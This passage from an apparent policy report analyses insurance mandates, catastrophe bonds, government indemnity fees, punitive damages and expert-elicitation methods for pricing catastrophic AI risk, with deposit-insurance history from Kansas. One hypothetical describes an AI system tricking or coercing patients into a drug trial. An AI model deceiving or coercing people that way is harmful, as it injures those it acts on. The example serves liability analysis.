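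The purpose of compulsion is now to make D pay for harm it would otherwise leave with its victims. If D must buy the $80m policy, D gets $50m of value, and its potential victims gain $40m a year in expected compensation that they could not otherwise have collected. The total benefit exceeds the cost by $10m, before counting any effect on how much care D takes.

A government could instead require each developer to hold enough assets to pay its claims. Trout reports that theorists disagree on which rule is better. Asset requirements may work better where the firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the accident's size. D would have to find another $4bn before it could operate under an asset requirement, while insurance would cost it $80m a year.

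The prospect of government rescue can also make cover worth less to a developer than it costs. If D has ample assets but expects taxpayers to meet half of any claim, cover is again worth $50m to it and costs $80m. Economists call this charity hazard. Unlike a shortage of assets, it may get worse as a company grows, because governments are more reluctant to let an important company fail. Trout thinks this hazard is growing in frontier AI, because American administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. The help could be a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans or government contracts. A compulsory fee would charge developers in advance for help they now expect to get free. This reason for compulsion applies to the richest developers too, but nobody knows how much help they expect.

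### What compulsion leaves unsolved

A mandate settles who has cover, but it may not make anyone more careful. Suppose D can spend $30m a year on care that halves its chance of an accident. Expected harm falls by $40m, so the care is worth its cost. Whether D pays for it depends on how much D saves. (Where D bears a loss itself, the figures include the extra 25% that D would pay to be rid of the risk.)

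| D's situation | D's yearly saving from care | Does D spend $30m? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, D can pay in full | $50m | Yes |
| No insurance, D can pay half | $25m | No |
| Compulsory cover, fee follows D's actual risk | $40m | Yes |
| Compulsory cover, flat fee recalculated each year | $10m | No |
| Compulsory cover, insurer cannot observe D's care | 0 | No |

If the fund sets each member's fee by its risk, compulsory membership makes a developer that could not pay for its accidents take care. If the fee is flat, D receives only a quarter of the saving it creates by taking care, because the other three members share the rest. If D could pay for its accidents in full, it would take care without insurance but stop once it joined the flat-fee fund. This is moral hazard, and compulsory membership spreads it to every developer that was careful because its own money was at stake.

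One remedy, which Trout attributes to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, is to insure only the losses that exceed the developer's own assets. D would keep its $4bn at risk and buy cover for the next $4bn at $40m a year. Taking care would save D $25m on its own losses, and another $20m on the fee if the insurer noticed. Even if the insurer didn't notice, D would be no more careless than it was without insurance.

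Compulsory membership also makes pricing mistakes harder to detect. When members leave a voluntary fund, its managers have some reason to think they are charging too much. Members of a compulsory fund can only complain, which is weaker evidence because they would complain about a fair fee too. A fund that charges D $40m instead of $80m may go on subsidising the most dangerous developer for years, until someone makes a claim.

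Developers may also leave the country. A pays $37.5m for cover worth $12.5m to it, so it would save $25m a year by moving somewhere without the scheme. If moving costs each developer the equivalent of $20m a year, A leaves. The fee for the other three then rises to $46.7m, so B leaves too. C now pays $60m for cover worth $50m, but it stays because the $10m loss is less than the cost of moving. The scheme has lost two of its four developers even though it is compulsory. Accurate fees would keep A, B and C, but a D that could pay only half of its claims would gain $30m a year by leaving. A government can prevent much of this by applying the duty to every developer that sells in its market, wherever the developer is based. It must then be willing to exclude a popular model if the developer refuses to comply.

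A large developer could also satisfy a mandate by buying a policy from a captive insurer, a subsidiary that it controls. No outsider would then check the policy's price or the models' safety. Victims may still be better off if the law makes the captive hold real reserves, but managers who underestimate their risk will not learn otherwise from their own subsidiary.

Finally, liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a report commissioned by the state, objects that insurance without liability would not make AI companies bear their costs. A company that is not legally responsible for a harm has nothing to insure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* raises another problem with the hypothetical case of an AI system that kills a million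 people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. For uninsurable risks, the article proposes punitive damages instead.

### A proposal modelled on nuclear power

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the fullest proposal for compulsory insurance. It would apply liability rules similar to those for American nuclear plants to "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these events by the money lost, the technical failure involved, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and things affected (such as a power grid).

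Liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and capped. Strict liability would remove most defences based on the developer's care or the victim's carelessness. Trout thinks developers are best placed to prevent such events, increasingly so as models act with less human direction. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer, not from the businesses that use its model. This would reduce litigation and the total risk insurers carry, so they could commit more of their capital to the developer's policy.

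The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a cap well above what a developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Trout also expects that raising the cap far beyond $200bn would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. That is a guess, and less development may be the right outcome if the risks are that large. Insurers could not cover anything close to $200bn. Elsewhere, Trout proposes a government indemnity for the part they cannot cover.

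Trout gives four reasons to make insurance compulsory. Two would hold even if fees were perfectly accurate: developers cannot pay for the worst harm they might do, and they may underestimate it. A premium turns an uncertain future cost into a bill that managers have to pay this year, whatever they believe about the risk. If D's managers think their risk is a tenth of its true size, spending the $30m on care will look like a waste to them unless it also cuts their premium by $40m.

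The third reason is that a mandate eliminates adverse selection and spreads risk over more members, which keeps premiums down. But accurate fees would fix adverse selection without a mandate, and a market with only a handful of developers offers little room to spread risk. The fourth is that insurers would act as private regulators by modeling the risks, inspecting developers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. The most disputed part of the case is whether they would do so.

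### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

Trout's 2025 article argues that a carelessly drafted mandate would achieve almost nothing, and contrasts two designs.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, mostly small; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude |
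| Amount | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Highly rated insurers only; no pure captives |

Under the broad design, Trout expects many insurers to compete. They would set prices low to win customers and collect data, wait to see what claims came in, and put little effort into prevention, since each policy would be small. The largest developers would use their captive insurers. Policies would exclude the catastrophes that most need attention wherever the law allowed.

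Under the narrow design, developers might find no insurer willing to sell the cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the amount insured. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500m. Trout wants the government to take advantage of that failure. It could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would return any surplus to them. If developers did not form one, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks no single insurer wants. Premiums would be higher in the pool than in a mutual, and Trout expects the pool to do less to prevent losses.

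Either way, developers would face one specialised insurer. Trout regards the monopoly as an advantage, because a single insurer keeps the whole benefit of research that makes developers safer instead of sharing it with rivals. Trout cites several studies, including work on Swiss housing insurance, as evidence that monopoly insurers do more to prevent losses. But the advantage depends on strict liability. Courts usually judge negligence against normal industry practice, so under a negligence rule a monopoly insurer could keep its claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

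The premium itself may not influence the richest developers much. At 10% of the amount insured, a $2bn policy costs $200m a year, a small sum for Anthropic, which has $131bn on hand. A discount for good behaviour would also be small compared with the cost of delaying a major release. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because a developer could not legally operate without it. The insurer would in effect be issuing licences. If it were a mutual, the developers seeking licences would own the body that issues them. They might be reluctant to shut down a fellow member, but they might also welcome the chance to restrain a competitor. Trout compares this to letting rival firms vote on each other's behaviour, which could help when one of them is about to make a mistake that would hurt them all.

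Trout answers three objections to using insurers in this way. One is that nobody can price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle to do so too, and that insurers can require specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each one is worth. Trout also argues that even crude prices based on a company's size would discourage it from expanding too fast. Relying on such prices is a large concession, because D can't lower its fee by taking more care if the fee depends only on its size.

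Another worry is that insurers would lobby to weaken liability. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. The last objection is that private regulation would stop governments from developing their own expertise. Trout admits this is a serious concern but notes that private and government regulation can reinforce each other. For example, insurers helped develop the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it.

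### Can insurers make developers safer?

Trout discusses at length a sceptical article by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue that the first effect of insurance is to make customers less careful. Inspections and risk-based prices reduce this effect but do not eliminate it, because they cost money and rely on imperfect information. Abraham and Schwarcz do not count deductibles, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves, as regulation, because they simply leave some of the risk uninsured.

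Competition discourages insurers from making customers safer than they would be without insurance. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival offering a lower price, or the customer may decide it no longer needs insurance. Safety codes also irritate customers, and an insurer whose advice turns out badly may be sued.

Insurers also profit when claims fall, even if harm does not. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Another found that insurers of company directors often do nothing effective to prevent corporate misconduct. A third found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than on running a fairer workplace.

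*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) applies this scepticism to AI, using two decades of cyber insurance as evidence. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks and kept quiet about them, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. When attackers changed tactics, past data became misleading. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

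Cyber insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because customers and brokers disliked anything more intrusive. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers did require some precautions, such as encryption, but often lacked good evidence about which ones worked. The lawyers they sent to handle an attack sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue the customer. Insurers therefore lost information that might have helped reduce the risk.

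Schwarcz and Wolff think most of these problems will be worse for AI. A victim may never learn that AI played a part in an attack. Experts agree on little beyond testing, audits and transparency, and few insurers employ people who could inspect a frontier model. A single failure could also cause more claims than insurers can pay. But Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers might do well with visible, frequent accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, because they can collect data on them. For other AI risks, they want governments to require companies to report risks and incidents, as California's frontier AI law of 2025 does. They concede that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require.

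Trout reads the history of cyber insurance more favourably. In 2017, two worldwide cyberattacks caused insured losses of about $3bn, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Trout blames the later jump in claims on the pandemic, which few people in any industry had planned for. However, cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes from their policies, and their profits don't show that they prevented any attacks.

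A narrow insurance mandate would change the conditions under which cyber insurers failed. They used weak questionnaires because customers who disliked an inspection could go elsewhere. A developer that had to buy from a single insurer could not, and that insurer could keep the benefits of its own research. Trout claimed in 2024 that none of the obstacles Abraham and Schwarcz describe would apply to catastrophic AI risk. That claim is too strong, because a monopoly insurer can insist on an inspection but still may not know what to look for or which precautions work. Experts borrowed from the developers would help, though they would be judging their own employers and competitors. Mandatory reporting would improve any insurer's information, so policymakers need not choose between it and mandatory insurance.

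### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply cover that insurers will not. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside in advance, it is available to victims even if the developer or its insurer goes bankrupt.

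To reward safety, the coupon would rise and fall with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices based on audits and tests. Nobody has built one yet, and it would face the measurement problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Reti and Weil think it could draw on the work of existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities.

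The contract must also define what counts as a catastrophe. Basing payment on a court award is accurate but may take years. Basing it on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the event may not correspond to actual harm. Basing it on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about who was responsible but makes each developer less concerned about its own failures. Reti and Weil suggest combining these triggers, for instance by setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

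They guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10–14% because the risk is uncertain. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m would support about $350m to $500m of cover. That is at most 0.5% of the $100bn accident in the earlier example. They think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years with a mandate and growing confidence among investors.

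At these prices, few developers would buy the bonds just to get rid of risk. On Reti and Weil's figures, $100m of cover has an expected payout of $2m a year and costs $10m to $14m. A developer that values cover at 25% more than its expected loss would pay up to $2.5m. It might pay more to satisfy a large customer or reassure its shareholders, but otherwise it would buy only if the law required it. Bonds are therefore more a substitute for insurers than for compulsion, and Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make them a condition of a licence.

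If investors need $8m to $12m a year above the expected payout to bear the risk, a mandate to buy bonds fails Einav and Finkelstein's welfare test when only the developer's own benefit counts. It could still pass if it protected victims whom the developer could not compensate, or prevented enough accidents.

An AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so bondholders would lose money when many of their other investments were doing badly. Reti and Weil reply that investors could also bet against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors could also stay away because they did not trust the index or did not understand what they were buying.

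## How could indemnity fees be set without a record of past disasters?

Insurers price car accidents from millions of past claims. No frontier developer has yet caused a $100bn accident, so a fund that charges developers for that risk would have no past claims on which to base its fees. A government can bear a much larger loss than an insurer, but it has no better idea of how likely the loss is.

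In 2024 Trout proposed an AI Disaster Insurance Program (revised in July 2025) for risks that private insurers cannot cover. Any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join. It would pay the government a fee for each such training run, and the government would pay the claims if the model caused a disaster. The fee would equal the expected harm. Officials would estimate how much harm a disaster would do, and surveyed experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely one is.

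Suppose officials put the harm from a cyberattack on power grids at $200bn and the harm from an engineered pandemic at $2 trillion. The surveyed experts estimate that a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the cyberattack and a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to the pandemic. The developer's fee is then $300m, with $200m for the cyberattack risk and $100m for the pandemic risk. If the developer removes dangerous biology from its training data and the experts halve their estimate for the pandemic, the fee falls by $50m. Trout considers this an advantage, because developers can see from the fee which risks to reduce.

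*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes that the government cover the largest AI losses, after insurers and developers have paid the first layers of loss. In return, the government could require premiums, security measures and disclosure.

### Charging developers after a smaller accident

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes using courts instead. Courts usually award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for malice or recklessness. Weil would let courts award them without either. Since no court could collect after an extinction, the developer would pay for that risk when its model causes a smaller accident with similar causes.

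Weil's own summary, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or coerces patients into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. If training and deploying the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of human extinction. Each plaintiff would receive

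S = N · (C_P/C_T) · (E_P/E_A)

where N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the expected compensable harm to everyone. E_P measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and E_A is the average of that figure over all the injuries. If 8 billion lives are worth $10m each, N is $80bn. A patient who suffered 1% of the harm would receive $800m, or $400m if preventing that injury would have done only half as much as average to reduce the extinction risk.

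Someone still has to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. The total would be a lower bound, since the evaluators would miss some of the ways. A jury would then choose a figure within the range that reasonable people might have reached before the accident. Weil's plan needs the same kind of estimate as Trout's, but only for models that have already hurt someone.

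The charge may also be far too small. Suppose that only one in ten such systems causes a smaller accident first. A developer that would owe $80bn after such an accident would then expect to pay $8bn, a tenth of the expected harm. To correct this, the court would have to charge $800bn, which no developer could pay. Weil defines C_T as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm actually done, so it is unclear which sum is intended.

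Developers could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small accidents are related to the large risk. Weil has not abandoned punitive damages, which the announcement of a February 2026 talk lists alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

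### Paying experts to be honest

Forecasters usually earn money for accuracy once the outcome is known, but this does not work for catastrophes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Lehmann points out that experts have little interest in a reward they would collect after a global catastrophe. An expert whose pay would be worthless after a disaster does best to report zero risk.

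Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. It compares respondents' answers with one another, so it can pay them immediately. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the others will choose each one. A respondent who chose answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The first term, the information score, is high for answers that are more common than people predicted. The second compares the respondent's own predictions, yⱼ, with the actual shares. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets how much it counts.

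A survey about one training run might produce these information scores:

| Estimated chance of a disaster | Share who chose it | Geometric-mean prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 50% | ln(0.35/0.50) = −0.36 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 20% | ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.22 |

The method needs a fixed list of answers, so experts choose a range instead of naming a probability. In this example, the fee could vary tenfold within the middle range alone.

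Experts expect a higher score for answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose that experts who consider a model dangerous expect 40% of the panel to agree, while those who consider it safe expect only 20% to call it dangerous. An expert in the first group believes the true share is 40% but knows that the second group's lower predictions will bring the average down. If the expert is right, the geometric mean of the panel's predictions is about 26.4%. Answering "dangerous" scores 0.42 and answering "safe" scores −0.17. An expert who thinks the model is safe expects to score 0.06 for saying so and −0.14 for answering "dangerous".

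Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each respondent does best by being honest if everyone else is. The proof assumes that all respondents start with the same beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, so people with the same opinion make the same predictions. It also assumes a panel so large that no single answer affects the totals. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes a rival method, reports that there is no known scenario in which people can reasonably be assumed to end up with the same beliefs.

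Small panels are another problem. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy and taking part can leave a respondent worse off. It adds that scores have no lower limit when someone predicts a share of zero. Researchers have designed versions for two or three people, but Lehmann finds that such improvements usually make the method more complicated. An AI panel could have dozens of members, though few would know much about any one unreleased model.

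### Why developers would understate the risk

Lehmann's review assumes that respondents care only about their reward, not about how the questioner uses their answers. Developers care a great deal about how their answers are used, because the answers determine their fees.

Suppose officials average 50 panel members' estimates of the chance of a $100bn disaster. A developer that believes the chance is 1% but answers zero lowers the average by 0.02 percentage points and its own fee by $20m. To offset that saving, officials could offer larger rewards for honesty. If an honest answer scores 0.59 more than a lie, as it does for the expert who thinks the model dangerous, the reward would have to be at least $34m per point. An outside expert who scored −0.36 would then owe $12m, so officials could apply such stakes only to developers, perhaps by adjusting their fees.

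If indemnity fees were based on a survey of risk estimates, whoever sets the fees could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. The developer would then gain nothing directly by understating its risk, but the fee would leave out the estimates of the people who know the model best. Developers might also exaggerate the danger of a rival's model to raise the rival's costs, or give low estimates for every developer and hope that the others do the same.

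Developers' employees would have less power to lower the fee if most of the panel were outside experts. If five of the 50 members work for developers and all answer zero while everyone else says 1%, the fee falls from $1bn to $900m. If officials used the median instead of the mean, it would not fall. But outsiders know less about any particular model, and the scoring method gives insiders little reason to share what they know. Suppose one employee knows of a hidden flaw, while 5% of a large panel call the model dangerous for other reasons and everyone predicts that share correctly. Both "dangerous" and "safe" then score ln(1), or zero. Knowing about the flaw doesn't help the employee predict how other people will answer, so honesty earns no higher score and even a small saving on the fee makes lying worthwhile.

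If the whole panel colludes to answer "safe" and predicts that everyone will do so, each member scores zero. The group loses nothing, because members' scores always add up to zero when α is 1. Trout would fine developers for colluding, but officials would have to prove an agreement, and five companies that answer repeated surveys could learn to give low estimates without one. Some managers also sincerely underestimate the danger, and a fine for collusion would not correct their estimates.

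Excluding developers from decisions about their own fees and giving outsiders a majority would probably protect the fees from manipulation. But the group would then be much like an ordinary expert panel, with less of the private information that was the reason for asking developers.

### What experiments have found

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names, products and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying or careless. Some participants earned a bonus for each item they claimed to recognise, which was 10 cents in the first experiment (133 participants) and 25 cents in the second (117 participants).

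| How participants earned money | Invented items "recognised", experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment unrelated to their answers | 20% | 24% |
| The same, plus the bonus | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus the bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the bonus. In another experiment, people claimed to recognise 21% of invented items under the truth serum, compared with 52% when they were asked to sign an oath of honesty instead. In a final test, people voted on whether each participant should give $4 to an arts agency. When the money was real, 44% voted in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Using the truth serum in the hypothetical vote reduced support to 47%.

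These effects are large, but Weaver and Prelec had told most of the truth-serum groups that honest people score higher and that an MIT professor had invented the method. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that most experiments test only whether people believe the claim. When Frank and colleagues (2017) paid people extra to report heads in coin tosses, the announcement reduced cheating, but showing people their scores added little. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no effect on answers about health, well-being and language skills, though people were slightly less likely to accept a preselected answer.

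Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closer to testing the scoring itself. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own and others' answers, and showed them the payments for each item. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments.

Peer prediction, a related method, has done badly. It pays each respondent for an answer that helps to predict another's. Lehmann reports that Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and a control group with fixed pay was more honest. The game was unusually easy to manipulate, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. Still, AI developers would also answer repeatedly, with more money at stake and plenty of mathematicians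 to work out the best strategy, so they would be harder to persuade that honest answers always earn the most.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for such methods is too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy yet. Simpler methods look more promising. Karger and colleagues (2021) told some of their 1,284 participants that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of people with a proven record. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of participants on fixed pay, and about as accurate as those of participants paid for being right. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for low-probability events when they scored forecasts against other people's combined forecasts. An AI panel could use either method and give actual probabilities instead of ranges, but its members would still be predicting one another's opinions, so they would earn money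 for repeating a mistake that everyone shared.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the fees to help pay for the research developers need to make their models safer. To decide which projects get the money, Trout recommends quadratic financing, a way of funding public goods, which benefit people whether or not they help to pay. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that a project with contributions c₁ to cₙ should receive

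F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Four contributions of $1m yield $16m, since (1+1+1+1)² = 16, and the fund pays $12m of that. One contribution of $4m yields $4m, and the fund adds nothing. The method subsidises projects that many developers want, while a developer pays the full cost of work that only it values.

This could fund the $300m research project described earlier, which would save each of five developers $200m but which none would pay for alone. If each contributes $12m, the formula yields $300m, of which the developers pay $60m and the fund pays $240m. No developer can safely leave the cost to the others, because four contributions would yield only $192m.

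More generally, a developer contributes until the value it gets from another dollar of research equals √cᵢ divided by the sum of all the contributors' square roots. These fractions add up to 1, so funding stops when another dollar of research is worth one dollar to all the contributors combined. Without a subsidy, funding stops when another dollar is worth one dollar to the one contributor who values it most.

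The formula counts only what contributors gain, but many victims of an AI disaster would never have contributed. Accurate fees would solve this, because research that protects the public would also lower developers' fees. If the fees were a tenth of what they should be, developers would undervalue such research, and so would the fund.

A fund with a limited budget can apply the formula to a fraction f of the money and simply add up the contributions for the rest:

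F = f · (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1−f) · (c₁ + … + cₙ)

This works best with a large crowd. If five identical developers receive no subsidy, they stop adding to research spending when another dollar would be worth $5 to them together. With f at 0.1, they stop at about $3.57, still far from the ideal of $1. With f at 0.5, they stop at $1.67.

Contributors can cheat easily if they can pretend to be several people. A developer that splits its $4m among four subsidiaries turns it into $16m. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates that, under a square-root voting rule for Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker with many fake accounts would need about $75,000. That is around 4,000 times less than if votes were proportional to money. Frontier developers are few and well known, so officials could stop this among them by checking who owns each contributor.

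Collusion is harder to stop. Four developers could each give $1m to a research group for work they would have paid for anyway, and receive $16m worth of that work. Buterin and colleagues argue that such cartels tend to break down. In their example, f is 0.1 and 100 people give $1,000 each to a project that pays out $1m, or $10,000 each. A member who gives nothing still receives $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, so is $801 better off.

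This reassurance does not apply to four developers under the full formula. Each gives $1m and gets $4m back, a gain of $3m. If one gives nothing, the total payout falls from $16m to $9m and its share is $2.25m, so it gains $0.75m less than if it had contributed. A low f would make the cartel less profitable, but with so few developers it would leave useful research badly underfunded. Officials would have to audit the projects, and so judge for themselves which research deserved the money.

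### When the experts are wrong

Even a perfect method for eliciting honest answers would reveal only what experts believe. People know whether they recognise a brand of rum, but nobody has seen enough disasters caused by frontier models to know how often they happen.

Take again the developer that can spend $0.5bn a year to cut the chance of a $100bn accident from 2% to 1%. A tenfold error in the experts' estimate could change its decision:

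| Experts' estimate of the risk | Fee without care | Fee with care | Does the developer spend $0.5bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true risk | $0.2bn | $0.1bn | No, it would save only $0.1bn |
| Correct | $2bn | $1bn | Yes |
| Ten times the true risk | $20bn | $10bn | Yes, and it would pay up to $10bn for the same care |

If the experts' estimate of the risk is ten times too low, developers take only precautions whose benefits are more than ten times their cost. If it is ten times too high, developers may waste billions on precautions or abandon projects whose benefits exceed their true risks. The experts must also notice when a developer becomes safer, because otherwise taking more precautions will not lower its fee.

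A scheme with too low a fee could be worse than no scheme. Without a scheme, a strictly liable developer with $100bn in assets would take care because doing so would save it $1bn. If the government paid all its claims, taking care would save the developer only $0.1bn on the underpriced fee, so it would stop taking care. Trout acknowledges that badly designed programmes of this kind create severe moral hazard. Weil's proposal to cover only the losses beyond a developer's own assets would reduce this hazard.

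After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so a fee for that risk would be a tax on it. This is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others. The fee could still make developers more careful, because they would pay it in advance. But no developer would pay it voluntarily, and nobody could ever check the price against an actual disaster.

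The fee would depend on probabilities that experts can hardly tell apart. If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, as in the example of Weil's formula, a 1 in 100 million chance of it means a fee of $800m per training run. At 1 in a million, the fee is $80bn, more than half of Anthropic's cash on hand. At 1 in 10,000, it is $8 trillion, which amounts to a ban. The government could cap the fee at something developers can afford, but a developer whose uncapped fee was well above the cap would save nothing by halving its risk.

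## What happened when other industries could choose whether to join an indemnity scheme?

The best evidence on voluntary indemnity schemes comes from banking, because banks fail often enough for economists to count the failures. Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states set up deposit insurance funds, which charged member banks a fee and repaid depositors when a member failed. Kansas and Washington let banks choose whether to join, while most of the other states required them to.

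### Kansas, where joining was voluntary

The Kansas deposit insurance fund opened in June 1909 to state-chartered banks that had been in business for at least a year and had passed an examination. Legislators made it voluntary because cautious banks objected to insuring the depositors of banks that were more likely to fail (Wheelock and Wilson 1994: *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure?*).

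The fee barely varied with a bank's risk. Members paid 0.05% a year on the amount by which their insured deposits exceeded their capital, which is the owners' own money and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. If the fund ran short, the rate could rise to 0.25%. A bank with $100,000 of insured deposits and $10,000 of capital paid $45 a year. If its owners put in another $5,000, the bank became much safer, but its fee fell by only $2.50.

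Even so, the fund grew for 14 years. By 1923 it had 681 member banks with $168m in deposits, and only 357 eligible banks, with $64m in deposits, had stayed out.

However, Wheelock and Kumbhakar (1995), in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?*, found that banks prone to taking risks were the most likely to join at the start. They also found both adverse selection and moral hazard throughout the fund's first ten years. Their data came from the balance sheets of 205 state banks in 1910, 1914, 1918 and 1920. Camacho-Gutiérrez and González-Cantú (2007) later reanalysed the same data in *Moral Hazard in a Voluntary Deposit Insurance System*.

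Simply comparing members with non-members can't separate the two effects, because members may have been riskier before they joined. Wheelock and Kumbhakar therefore first estimated how likely each bank was to be a member, based on its age, the number of state banks per resident in its county, and the share of those banks that had joined. They then tested whether banks with a higher predicted chance of membership had riskier finances, after allowing for local conditions such as population growth and land values. Membership lowered a bank's ratio of capital to assets by an estimated 2.81 percentage points, when the average bank's ratio was about 17%. It had no significant effect on three other measures of risk, including cash as a share of deposits.

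This method works only if insured neighbours affect a bank's capital solely by making the bank more likely to join. That may not be true, since an uninsured bank might cut its capital to compete with insured ones. Camacho-Gutiérrez and González-Cantú, in an unpublished draft, allowed for lasting differences between banks and found a smaller effect of 1.15 points. They also found that members kept less surplus relative to their loans. So moral hazard seems real, but its size is uncertain.

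Adverse selection probably explains much of the early gap. In 1910, about a year after the fund opened, members in Wheelock and Wilson's sample had capital worth 18.8% of their assets, compared with 23.8% for other state banks. Members had not had long to change their behaviour. They could also hide little, because the state published every bank's balance sheet. The fund attracted risky banks mainly because it set its fee without using what officials already knew about them.

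In the six years after farm prices collapsed in 1920, 94 members and 28 non-members failed, or about 14% and 8% of their respective numbers in 1923. *Deposit Insurance and Bank Failures* (Wheelock, 1992) also found that insured banks were more likely to fail, and that insurance mattered most for banks already close to failure. But Wheelock and Wilson, who followed 259 banks, 47 of which failed by September 1928, found that membership made no clear difference to the risk of failure after they allowed for the year and for ratios such as capital to assets. Members apparently failed more often because they had smaller buffers against losses.

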